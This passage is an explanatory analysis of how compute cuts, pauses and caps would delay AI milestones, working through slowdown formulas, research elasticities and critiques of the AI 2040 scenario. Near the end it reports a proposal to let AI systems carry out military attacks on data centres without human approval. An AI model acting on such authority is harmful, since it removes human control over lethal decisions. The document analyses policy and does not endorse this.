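The formula has the same limits as the AI Futures Project's analysis at both extremes of φ. If φ is 0, improvements never get harder and N is k^a, which is 2.5 for a tenfold cut when a is 0.4. This matches the long-run rate in the table above, where software growth stayed constant. If φ is very large, the exponent approaches 1 and N approaches the full factor of 10, because the company can barely improve its software and has to make up for the missing compute by training for longer.

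Realistic values fall between them:

| Difficulty exponent φ | N if a = 0.4 | N if a = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.6 |

The two columns may help explain why the estimate falls from 6 to 5 for an earlier cut. In the AI Futures Model, a is about 0.4 today and approaches 0.65 as coding labour becomes abundant, because research is then limited mainly by experiments. A cut during takeoff therefore slows research more than one made while coding labour is still scarce.

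The project also simulated the cut in its full model, without the simplifications in the derivation. With its median inputs, N ranged only from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable AI was when the cut came. Most of the uncertainty in N came from not knowing how fast software is improving today. Under the research law, if research effort grows at a known rate, faster software growth implies that improvements are getting harder more slowly, which means a lower φ and a smaller slowdown. The other important input was a.

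METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, provides a rough cross-check. Its model uses the same research law but has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It puts φ between 0.3 and 1, and its other ranges imply an a of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. With these values, the formula gives an N between 4.3 and 8.7. This is only weak confirmation, because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and calls his inputs educated guesses.

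Kwa found that the relative weight of labour and compute hardly affects the date in his forecast, because both grow quickly. The weight matters a lot when compute is cut, because labour doesn't fall with it. With φ in the middle of METR's range, N is 5.1 if compute has its lowest weight and 8.5 if it has its highest. Inputs that made little difference in an ordinary forecast are therefore worth rechecking before they are reused for a cut.

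### The comparison case

N comes from comparing a company whose compute drops and then stays constant with one whose compute stays constant throughout, with staff numbers constant in both. The following example shows how far off the date can be when a forecaster uses N for a different comparison.

Suppose a milestone needs 100 times as much effective compute. Until now, compute has tripled and effective compute has grown tenfold each year. Let a be 0.4 and φ be 0.5, so the formula gives an N of 4 for a tenfold cut. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume AI doesn't help with research.

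| What happens from today | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Compute and staff keep growing | 2 years |
| Both stop growing | 5.5 years |
| Compute drops tenfold, and both stop growing | 24 years |
| Compute drops tenfold, then both grow as before | 3.6 years |

Multiplying the ordinary forecast of 2 years by 4 gives 8 years. The true time is 24 years if compute stays down, and less than 4 years if it starts growing again. Multiplying the 5.5 years by 4 gives 22 years, which is close to the 24 years for compute that stays down.

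For a cut that lasts, the delay is:

delay = N × (time left if compute and staff stop growing) − (time left in the ordinary forecast)

This gives 20 years in the example, compared with 22 in the full calculation. The figure is lower because the formula for N ignores the slow period right after the cut, before progress recovers. Nearer milestones fall mostly within that period, so they have higher slowdown factors. In the same example, the factor is 10 just after the cut, 7.1 for the next doubling of effective compute, 5.2 for the next tenfold increase and 4.4 for the hundredfold increase.

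The older method misses most of this effect. In the example, multiplying S by C and leaving past training in the total gives 6.1 years for the first tenfold increase after the cut, instead of 8.7.

If compute grows again after the cut, N is the wrong tool for estimating the delay, because the delay has an upper limit, as it does after a one-time halving. Compute that triples every year makes up a tenfold loss in 2.1 years, so the milestone can't be delayed by more than that. The delay in the example is shorter, at 1.6 years, because staff numbers never fell behind. Whether compute grows again therefore matters far more than the exact value of N.

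#### Using N with a published forecast

Published forecasts include a lot of growth. In METR's simple model, for example, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and the number of researchers doubles every year. Three years after a tenfold cut with no regrowth, a company would have about 1/176 of the compute projected in this model. A slowdown factor of 6 accounts only for the tenfold cut, not for the missed growth.

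Some forecasters also adjust their dates for developments that a cut might prevent. In August 2026, Lifland expected a faster takeoff than his model predicted, mainly because AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These adjustments, as the AI Futures Project describes them, make sense for an ordinary forecast. However, a forecaster should remove this one before applying N, because a company that can't add chips gains little from faster chip production.

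Applying the slowdown factor to the original forecast, rather than to a forecast in which compute growth has stopped, can move the date many years earlier. According to a reader of the August forecasts, one set of AI Futures Project medians put the Automated Coder in October 2027 and the superhuman AI researcher 13 months later, in November 2028. Multiplying those 13 months by a slowdown factor of 6 gives six and a half years and a date of April 2034. But if stopping growth alone would stretch the 13 months to two years, the same factor gives 12 years and a date of October 2039. This much lengthening is plausible, since in the project's older simulation, stopping compute growth at the start of 2029 increased the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1.3 years to 4.

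Subtracting one median from another is also a risky way to get the length of a gap. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's overall median for the superhuman AI researcher, December 2028, was a month later than his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, although the reader expected the AI researcher to come first. Multiplying a gap of minus one month by 6 would be meaningless. A forecaster with access to the simulations can avoid this problem by applying the compute cut within each run and taking the median of the resulting dates.

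#### The date of the cut

As with any slowdown, a later cut causes a shorter delay. If progress becomes six times slower, a milestone that was five years away with constant inputs is delayed by 25 years, and one that was six months away is delayed by two and a half years.

One reader of the July analysis modelled a military strike that removed 90% of the leading company's present and future compute and also damaged the supply chain for AI chips. In that model, an early strike delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years. The delay shrank to six months as the strike moved closer to the date when the company would have finished training a superintelligence. These figures come from a comment with few details, but the arithmetic also implies that later strikes cause shorter delays.

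### Which way the simplifications push the answer

The newer model treats AI training as a single run that never ends, in which all past training stays useful. Real developers sometimes start from scratch, for example to use a new design that doesn't work with the old system. In the worked example, a company with constant compute could build a new system as good as its current one in about four months. After a tenfold cut, that would take two and a half years, even with the better methods it found along the way. Because the model leaves out this rebuilding time, the AI Futures Project thinks a tenfold cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the model's estimate. A company might save some of that time by training the new system on the old one's outputs.

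**Cutting every use equally.** The estimate assumes that experiments, AI researchers and final training all lose the same share of their compute. A company could choose a better split, so this assumption overstates the slowdown. To see by how much, let training compute fall by a factor k_T and experiment compute by a factor k_X, and leave AI researchers aside. The derivation then gives:

N = (k_X^a × k_T^φ)^(1 ÷ (1 + φ))

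With a at 0.4 and φ at 1, a tenfold cut to experiments alone makes progress 1.6 times slower in the long run. A tenfold cut to training alone makes it 3.2 times slower, and cutting both gives the 5.0 found above. A company that used to split its compute evenly between the two does best to move chips to training until training has about 70% of them, but this only lowers N from 5.0 to 4.7.

A company can also respond to a cut by changing the share of its compute that goes to research. Suppose it has 100 units, half for research and half for customers, and a cut leaves it with 10. If it stops serving customers and puts all 10 into research, its research compute falls fivefold. If it needs the income and keeps 8 units for customers, its research compute falls 25-fold. With the exponent that turns a tenfold cut into a sixfold slowdown, progress would be about 3.5 times slower in the first case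 and 12 times slower in the second. This range is wider than the project's 80% interval, so when converting a cut in a company's total compute, it makes sense to settle how the company would divide what remains before refining a and φ.

The formula assumes a constant elasticity, using a single value of *a* for the whole tenfold range. The project considers this roughly right during takeoff, when experiments limit research most. It is less reliable for a cut made today. Using the takeoff value of *a* for an early cut overstates the slowdown, as the drop from 6 to 5 in the simulations suggests. Using today's value understates it slightly, because the cut makes compute scarcer relative to staff, so research depends on compute more.

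**AI and human researchers.** AI systems that do research run on the same chips as experiments, so a compute cut reduces both. The formula includes only the loss of experiments, so it understates the slowdown. The loss of AI labour matters less as automation nears completion, because a company then has more AI labour than it can supply with experiments. A company that lost most of its chips might have to lay off human staff, or it might hire more to use the remaining chips better.

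The formula doesn't account for MIT FutureTech's finding that some methods help more as compute rises. A company with a tenth of the compute would get less from these methods, and it would learn less from its small experiments about which ones work at large scale. This omission also makes the estimated slowdown too small.

Most of these simplifications make N too low for a given cut in research compute. The main exception is the freedom to take chips from customers, which could outweigh all the others at a company with many customers.

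### Training time in forecasts without a cut

The AI Futures Project changed its model to study policies that reduce compute, but the change also affected its ordinary forecasts. In the earlier version, a company benefited from new methods as soon as it discovered them. The new version explicitly simulates the training run, and in August 2026 the project reported that this leads to a somewhat slower takeoff and a lower chance of a very fast one.

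Having to train with each new method before it takes effect lengthens very fast takeoffs by the largest proportion. Suppose software growth jumps from 1 OOM a year to 10 while compute stays constant. If new methods took effect immediately, the next 3 OOMs of effective compute would take 3.6 months. When the company has to train with each method first, r starts at 1 and climbs towards 10, and the same progress takes 4.8 months, a third longer. If software growth jumped to 100 OOMs a year, the 3 OOMs would take 18 days instead of 11, which is two-thirds longer. In a takeoff that lasts several years, the extra time would be a small fraction of the total.

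*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that, with Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. That version ignored training time, which made the modelled takeoff too fast, so the correction lowers both figures. Lifland's own estimates at the time were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and partly because a company with plentiful AI labour could turn to research that needs less compute. These omissions make the modelled takeoff too slow.

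The project suspects it has overlooked other delays of the same kind. To allow for research steps that must happen in sequence but aren't in the model, Halstead set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations.

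## Estimating how strongly research speed depends on compute and people

The formulas for slower compute growth and for compute cuts need values for the elasticity a, the difficulty exponent φ and the weight of people's work in research effort. Nobody has measured any of these well. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the values in its model are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. A tenfold compute cut can turn a two-year wait into anything from 7 to 15 years, depending on which of the forecasters' values we use.

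### Experiment compute

Estimates of the elasticity a come from asking people who know the work, because nobody has tested what happens when a leading company loses most of its chips.

The AI Futures Project's value of about 0.4 comes from polling AI researchers. Greenblatt expects that a company with the same staff but a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. His rule of thumb is an exponent of 0.5, and he gets 0.43 from the survey numbers behind *AI 2027*. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. That implies an exponent of 0.7, though the researcher may have been thinking of final training runs as well as experiments.

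The exponent should be higher once AI does the research, because the AI researchers need chips too. Greenblatt starts from 0.5 for experiments. He gives labour the other 0.5, then halves it to 0.25 because losing chips reduces the number of AI workers running in parallel, but not their speed or ability. The total is 0.75, so a fivefold cut in chips makes algorithmic progress 3.3 times slower. He rounds this up to 3.5 because he expects experiments to matter more by then.

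If φ is 1, a tenfold cut gives a slowdown factor N of 5.0 when a is 0.4, 5.6 when it is 0.5 and 7.5 when it is 0.75. A milestone that would be two years away with constant compute and staff then takes 10, 11 or 15 years.

### People

The AI Futures Model's estimate is that multiplying coding labour by 100 doubles or triples research effort, which implies an exponent of 0.15 to 0.24. The model also caps the gain from coding labour at 15-fold, but the project is very unsure about this ceiling and gives it a 90% interval of 2 to 201.

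Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, estimate the weights from spending instead of opinions. They assume that a company divides its research budget well, so it gets as much from its last dollar of compute as from its last dollar of salaries. Otherwise, it could do better by moving money from one to the other. An input's share of the budget then equals its share of the effect on research. They guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending, so they give compute a weight of about two-thirds and labour about one-third.

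Whitfill and colleagues use this estimate in the version of their model that includes labour, but they give the two-thirds weight to labour instead of compute. They seem to have swapped the weights by mistake, because they also take a value of 0.95 for returns to research from the same essay, and that value can be derived only if compute has the larger weight. With the weights corrected, halving the growth of compute that had been tripling every year lowers time-horizon growth by 46%, not 41%.

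The polls and the budgets imply similar weights for compute relative to labour. The polled exponents are 0.4 for compute and 0.15 to 0.24 for labour, so compute makes up 63% to 73% of their sum, almost the same range as its share of spending. But Ho and Whitfill's weights add up to 1 by assumption, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort, while the polled exponents add up to roughly 0.6, so doubling both raises effort only about 1.5 times. Budget shares can't settle which sum is right, because they measure only how much one input matters relative to the other.

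Compute's share has probably risen since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending is for serving customers, but salaries are unlikely to have grown as fast.

Labour's exponent matters most when a slowdown reduces staff, for example through immigration rules. Suppose a company permanently loses half its researchers, and software supplies half of its progress. A milestone two years away is then delayed by about one month if labour's exponent is 0.15, almost three months if it is a third, and five and a half months if it is two-thirds. These figures slightly overstate the delay because software growth partly recovers.

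### Whether people can replace chips

A constant exponent is a reasonable approximation for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on whether researchers can make up for missing compute with more labour. Economists often use a formula that covers every case from free substitution to none:

research effort = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) is 1 if compute and labour replace each other freely. As ρ approaches 0, research effort approaches the square root of the product of compute and labour. ρ is negative if a shortage of one input limits what the other can contribute. The 0.5s give both inputs equal weight at the start.

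Suppose a company has one unit each of compute and labour, and AI raises its labour a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If ρ is −0.2, compute contributes 0.5 to the sum and labour contributes 0.5 × 100^−0.2, or 0.2. Raising the sum, 0.7, to the power of −5 gives 6, so research goes six times faster. The last two columns of the table show how much research effort remains after a tenfold compute cut, first with the original labour and then with a hundred times as much.

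| How the inputs combine | Gain from 100 times the labour | Most that labour alone can give | Left after a cut today | Left after a cut with abundant labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freely replace each other (ρ = 1) | 50 times | no limit | 55% | 99% |
| Partly replace each other (ρ = 0) | 10 times | no limit | 32% | 32% |
| Hold each other back somewhat (ρ = −0.2) | 6 times | 32 times | 28% | 17% |
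| Needed in fixed proportions | none | none | 10% | 10% |

Changing ρ from 0 to −0.2 makes little difference to the effect of a cut today, but it nearly halves the remaining research speed when labour is abundant. The table doesn't account for the AI researchers that the company would lose along with the chips. If the company also lost nine-tenths of its labour, every figure in the last column would be 10%.

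The formula also implies that researchers' guesses in the polls about the benefit of more compute, like the one from the Gemini team, understate the harm from losing it. When ρ is −0.2, ten times the compute speeds up research by a factor of 2.8, but a tenth of the compute slows it by a factor of 3.6.

#### Attempts to measure substitution

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how four AI companies divided their research spending between compute and labour as prices changed. Its estimate of how easily one can replace the other depends on what counts as an experiment. Computing operations have become much cheaper relative to wages. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, those experiments have become cheaper too, and companies responded by running many more of them, which suggests that compute and labour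 replace each other easily. But if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest training run, experiments have become more expensive and companies kept running them anyway, which suggests that labour is a very poor replacement for compute.

Cunningham and other economists, whose own model appears below, call the findings inconclusive. One reader pointed out that research compute per employee hasn't risen much since 2018, which weakens the case that labour is a poor replacement for compute. The reader also noted that companies could hire more workers but not much faster or cleverer ones. The data therefore can't rule out that superhuman researchers would need fewer experiments.

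How strongly research speed depends on compute is determined largely by whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls this a key point of disagreement about rapid software progress. If the methods do carry over, a company with few chips can find good ones by testing them on small models.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, responds to Epoch AI's wider objection that if compute and labour hold each other back, software progress can speed up only until compute runs short. Epoch AI conceded that no good estimate of this effect exists for AI research, but thought that evidence from other industries should count. In one case Davidson works through, with ρ at −0.2, research speed approaches a ceiling of 32 times its original level,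 so compute could be a real constraint and still allow a very large speedup.

AI might also get more research out of the same chips. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers suggested that abundant AI labour could design better experiments, remove subtle bugs, stop failing runs early and concentrate on improvements that need little compute. They guessed that this might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. Their suggestions are a good reason to doubt that compute puts a fixed ceiling on research speed. They are a weaker reason to expect a short delay after a cut in compute, because a company that already uses these methods before the cut can't gain from them again afterwards.

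The speedup from adding labour may also have a limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that standard models let research go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results, and some experiments have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell therefore models research as limited by whichever is scarcer, the inputs or the tools for using them in parallel.

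A compute cut would be less harmful if a company were running more AI researchers than it could coordinate. If it had three times as many, for example, it could shut down two-thirds of them and lose only experiments. Forecasters have no estimate of how close any company is to having such a surplus.

### How fast software is improving

Forecasters can't observe φ directly, so they infer it from two growth rates. Under the research law, when both rates are steady:

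φ = growth of research effort ÷ growth of software efficiency

For OpenAI since late 2022, Ho and Whitfill use compute growth of about 3.7-fold a year, staff growth of 2.3-fold and software growth of 3-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Weighting compute by two-thirds and labour by one-third gives 1.15 for research effort, and dividing that by the 1.1 for software gives a φ of about 1.05.

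In this calculation, φ also depends on a. If doubling the inputs raises research effort only 1.5 times, as the polls suggest, research effort has grown more slowly than Ho and Whitfill assume. The same software growth then implies that improvements have been easier to find. Taking a from the polls and φ from the budget method therefore combines inconsistent assumptions about how fast research effort has grown. With a at 0.4 and φ at 1.05, a tenfold cut gives an N of 5.1. Recalculating φ from the lower exponents gives about 0.6, which reduces N to about 4.2.

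Research effort is hard to measure too. Ho and Whitfill also measured it by counting published papers, which gave central estimates of φ below 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, though with wide intervals. Both methods miss ideas that come from elsewhere. For example, the transformer uses a way of connecting layers that computer-vision researchers developed. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and therefore the estimate of φ.

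The growth of software efficiency is even more uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect the main estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for the same pre-training result fell 3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 (2019) fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues, who include later stages of training, estimate 3.5-fold a year, with an interval of 2-fold to 37-fold. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated 10-fold a year, also for the whole training process.

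These numbers partly measure different things. Pre-training estimates leave out reinforcement learning and other recent sources of progress, so they are probably too low for today's systems. The estimates for the whole process rely on incomplete data, because companies have released little about their training compute since 2024.

The next table shows how the uncertainty changes the estimated effect of a tenfold cut. It assumes that a is 0.5, that labour's exponent is 0.25, and that compute has been tripling and staff doubling every year. Under these assumptions, research effort has been roughly doubling every year.

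| Software growth per year | φ | N | A two-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.8 | 6.6 | 13 years |
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 5.7 | 11 years |
| 3.5-fold | 0.6 | 4.8 | 10 years |
| 10-fold | 0.3 | 4.2 | 8 years |
| 37-fold | 0.2 | 3.8 | 8 years |

This rate accounts for most of the spread in N in the AI Futures Project's simulations, because it measures how easily a company that loses chips can make up for them by finding better methods.

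The rate of software progress also determines how much overall progress continues when training compute stops growing. If training compute had been tripling each year, software would account for 27% of progress if it improved 1.5-fold a year and 68% if it improved tenfold. Progress would initially continue at that share of its previous rate, then slow further as the loss of experiments slowed software too.

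### Improvements that need more compute

In the MIT FutureTech study, Gundlach and colleagues found that software gains depend heavily on scale. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

If compute stopped growing and software improved at the small-scale rate, a tenfold gain from software would take 5.7 years instead of 2.5. This may be too pessimistic, because a company whose compute stopped growing would still be training very large systems and would lose only the benefits of further scaling.

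Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme model, which in the notation used here is:

capability = (the smaller of S and C) × C

If software (S) and compute (C) are both 100, capability is 10,000. If researchers then improve software tenfold while compute stays at 100, capability doesn't change, because the company can't use the better methods. If compute then also rises tenfold, capability jumps to a million. Here, progress stops soon after compute stops growing, and catches up suddenly if compute growth resumes. An ordinary model, which multiplies S by C, would show steady progress throughout.

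But the same evidence may instead reflect researchers' incentives. Companies expected more compute every year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well at larger scales and little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that suit the chips they have. The historical rate of software progress at small scales would then understate what software could do. The distinction matters more for a long freeze in compute than for a brief one, since redirecting research takes time.

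### Feedback from research done by AI

Slower progress also delays the AI systems that would have sped up research. How much this adds to the delay depends on how much AI research speeds up as AI improves.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in compute or staff. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. They assume that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, which makes φ equal to 1. Under these assumptions, progress keeps accelerating if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

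To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period found no clear benefit to engineers, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

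The conclusion depends on the rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same research effort produces about twice as much progress and the threshold drops to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. If the real gain in research output was only twofold, the gain is 4% a point, which is below the threshold at either rate of software progress. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress.

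Feedback lengthens delays even below the threshold. At 9% a point, each improvement in software leads to another 0.56 times as large, and the whole series, including the original improvement, adds up to 2.3 times the original. A slowdown that directly removes 1 order of magnitude of software progress would therefore remove 2.3 orders of magnitude in the long run. If the gain from AI were twofold instead of fourfold, the long-run loss would be 1.4 orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Model already simulates AI's help with research, so a forecaster who uses it would double-count this loss by adding it separately.

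The feedback has probably become stronger than the average since early 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. METR also found that development at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

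A more controlled test gave weaker results. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Volunteers had already made it 33 times faster to train through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because the models started from a heavily optimized version, but research at a leading company is hard for the same reason.

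Strong feedback may also be temporary. Suppose a training run has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper makes the whole run 1.8 times cheaper, and even making it free would only make the run 2 times cheaper. A forecaster who measured feedback while that step was improving would expect the acceleration to continue, even though it was about to stop.

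### One compute cut with three sets of inputs

The last table shows how a permanent tenfold cut affects a milestone that would otherwise take two years with constant compute and staff. As before, labour's exponent is a/2, and φ follows from a and the rate of software growth.

| | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity to experiment compute, a | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Labour's exponent | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
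| Software growth per year | 10-fold | 3.5-fold | 2-fold |
| Difficulty exponent, φ | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slowdown factor, N | 3.3 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Time to the milestone | 7 years | 10 years | 15 years |

The range for N is close to the AI Futures Project's 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Varying a across its range, with software growth at its middle value, moves the milestone from 8 to 14 years away. Varying only software growth moves it from 8 to 11 years away. With these ranges, a matters more than software growth, but the reverse is true in the project's simulations. The ranking depends on how widely each input can vary, so better measurements of both would be useful.

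A company could measure a most directly by randomly giving its research teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they achieve. Ho and Whitfill propose such an experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. On the AI Futures Project's numbers, the answers should be about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.3 times with twice the compute, and 1.5 times with both. If managers answered "twice as fast" for both, the polled exponents would be too low.

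The easiest way to improve estimates of software growth would be for companies to publish the training compute of their models since 2024. Testing old and new methods at several sizes would show how much of the progress depends on scale, although only a few companies can afford the largest sizes. Trammell suggests measuring the limits of parallel research by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as NanoGPT training, for a fixed time. The time is fixed because a group that works for longer also runs into harder problems, which could make it hard to separate the effect of φ from the limits of working in parallel.

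## Pauses and caps that end or bind only some developers

The conversions so far assume a slowdown that lasts and applies to every developer. Most restrictions that companies and governments have tried or proposed would end after a while or bind only some developers. A one-year pause of this kind usually delays a milestone by less than a year, because inputs it doesn't cover keep growing, unused methods accumulate, and developers it doesn't bind keep working.

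A milestone 3 OOMs of effective compute away would normally arrive in three years if progress is 1 OOM a year, half from training compute and half from software. Suppose every developer stops research and training for a year while chip factories keep working. When the pause ends, developers have an extra year's worth of chips, and their first large training runs recover half an OOM. The remaining 2.5 OOMs take two and a half years after the pause, so the milestone arrives six months late.

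| What continues during a one-year pause | Delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months |
| Chip production | 6 months |
| Chip production, and software research at half speed | 3 months |
| Everything except final training runs | the time needed to train a new system |

A pause can also delay milestones by more than its own length. If developers can't use new chips, investors may stop paying for them, and research teams may break up. Developers would then resume from a lower level of compute and staff, as they would after a cut.

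### Compute that builds up during a pause

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, is a recommendation written as a story. In it, the United States and China agree to pause software progress around 2030, just before AI research would begin a runaway acceleration, but keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the added compute would make the last stage of progress to superintelligence much faster if the deal broke down.

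In the scenario, compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, or roughly 100-fold in the first three years. The plan estimates that ten times the compute makes the final stretch about 5 times faster, the reverse of its estimate that a tenfold cut makes it about 5 times slower. A hundred times the compute therefore makes it about 25 times faster.

Suppose the stretch would have lasted from January 2030 to January 2031. If the deal collapses in January 2033, the same stretch takes 365 ÷ 25, or about 15 days. Superintelligence arrives in mid-January 2033, so a three-year pause has gained about two years:

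net delay = length of the pause + shortened stretch − original stretch

The result hardly depends on the factor of 5. If the factor is instead 3.5 or 8, the ends of the 80% interval for a tenfold cut, the stretch takes between 6 and 30 days, and the net delay is still between 2.0 and 2.1 years. The length of the original stretch matters much more. The net delay is two and a half years if the stretch would have taken six months, but only about 13 months if it would have taken two years.

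If the stretch is longer than the pause, the formula can give a negative delay, meaning that the pause brought superintelligence forward. That can't be right if compute grows no faster during the pause than it would have anyway, because the same chips would have shortened the stretch without a pause too. So the original stretch has to include ordinary compute growth.

By 2040, compute in the scenario has grown roughly another 100-fold. Forethought calculates that the final stretch would then run about 600 times faster, which turns a year into 14 or 15 hours. This calculation extrapolates an estimate for one tenfold increase to four, and it allows no time for experiments that must run one after another. If two months of the original year went to such experiments, the stretch would take at least two months however much compute there was. A collapse in 2033 would then give a net delay of about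 two years and two months.

Forethought worries most about a change that the net delay doesn't measure. Superintelligence would arrive two years later, but people would have two weeks instead of a year to notice problems and respond as it emerged. More countries and companies would also own enough compute to try to build it. Forethought considers this a small drawback for someone who thinks the default path almost certainly ends in disaster, but a large one for someone who expects scarce compute to prevent a runaway by default.

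Algorithms accumulate as well. Under the plan, companies publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could immediately use all the forbidden ones. It would still have to train a system with them to get the full benefit, but with 100 times the compute that wouldn't take long.

#### The authors' answer

The AI Futures Project acknowledges in *How to pace the US frontier* that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement dissolves, and says this is why *AI 2040* includes "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would stand in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the other side. Each country's chips would need regular permission messages from its rival to keep running, and a country that broke the deal would lose its data centres.

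If this worked, it would restore most of the delay. Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in storage, at about its level before the deal. With only that reserve left, the final stretch would again take around a year, and a three-year pause would delay superintelligence by about three years.

This threat has to work within days, however. If the whole period lasts two weeks, a rival that spends several days detecting a violation and several more deliberating has used up most of the time available. Forethought's main doubt is whether the rival would carry out the threat. The rival would lose its own data centres if it destroyed the other side's, and the violator might already have copied its AI elsewhere. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting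 highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would also give AI systems the power to attack another country on their own.

#### Holding hardware down instead

The alternative is to stop building chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. If such a deal collapsed after three years, developers would have no more compute than at the start. The rest of the final stretch would take at least as long as it would have without the deal, so no burst of progress would shorten the delay.

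Forethought leans towards starting this way, partly because it is easier to reverse. Governments that change their minds can build data centres later, but few would agree to demolish existing ones. The main argument for the original plan is safety, because scarce compute would draw developers away from large models that reason in readable text and towards smaller models that reason in internal numbers people can't read. Improved software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

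One critic of *AI 2040* would go further and dismantle the supply chain, including the lithography machines that print advanced chips. The critic estimates that rebuilding it and training leading systems again would take 10 to 20 years, so a deal that lasted only three years would delay superintelligence by 13 to 23 years. *AI 2040* accepts that this might be as good as its own plan or better, but raises a concern about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage while data centres are plentiful, but a large one if they had been dismantled.

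### When only one developer stops

If a single company pauses, its own milestone is late by up to the length of the pause. The *frontier* milestone, the date on which anyone gets there, depends on the next developer too:

frontier delay = the smaller of (the leader's delay) and (the gap to the next developer)

Suppose the leader would reach a milestone in 24 months and its closest competitor in 28.

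| What the leader does | Leader arrives | Competitor arrives | Frontier delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | month 24 | month 28 | none |
| Pauses for 2 months | month 26 | month 28 | 2 months |
| Pauses for 12 months | month 36 | month 28 | 4 months |
| Pauses for 12 months, and the competitor slows to 80% of its speed | month 36 | month 35 | 11 months |

The simple rule does not hold for the last row, because the gap was measured while the competitor was learning from the leader. A competitor that trains on the leader's outputs or copies its methods slows down when the leader does.

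The AI Futures Project expects this effect between the United States and China. It estimates that the American lead is about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress relies on American models and algorithms. If the gap is six months, China would be advancing at half speed during that year.

If that continued, and the United States never resumed, the delay would keep growing. China would need one year to reach today's American frontier and three more to reach a milestone 18 months beyond it, so the milestone would arrive after four years instead of one and a half. But China may not stay at half speed for long, because a country that suddenly took the lead would probably invest more. The AI Futures Project also expects the United States to speed up again before losing its lead, so it treats about a year as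 the most time that domestic restrictions can gain unless China joins in.

If China could steal US models at will, racing ahead would add little to the real US lead. Slowing down while companies improved their security might even leave the United States further ahead once AI became superhuman.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

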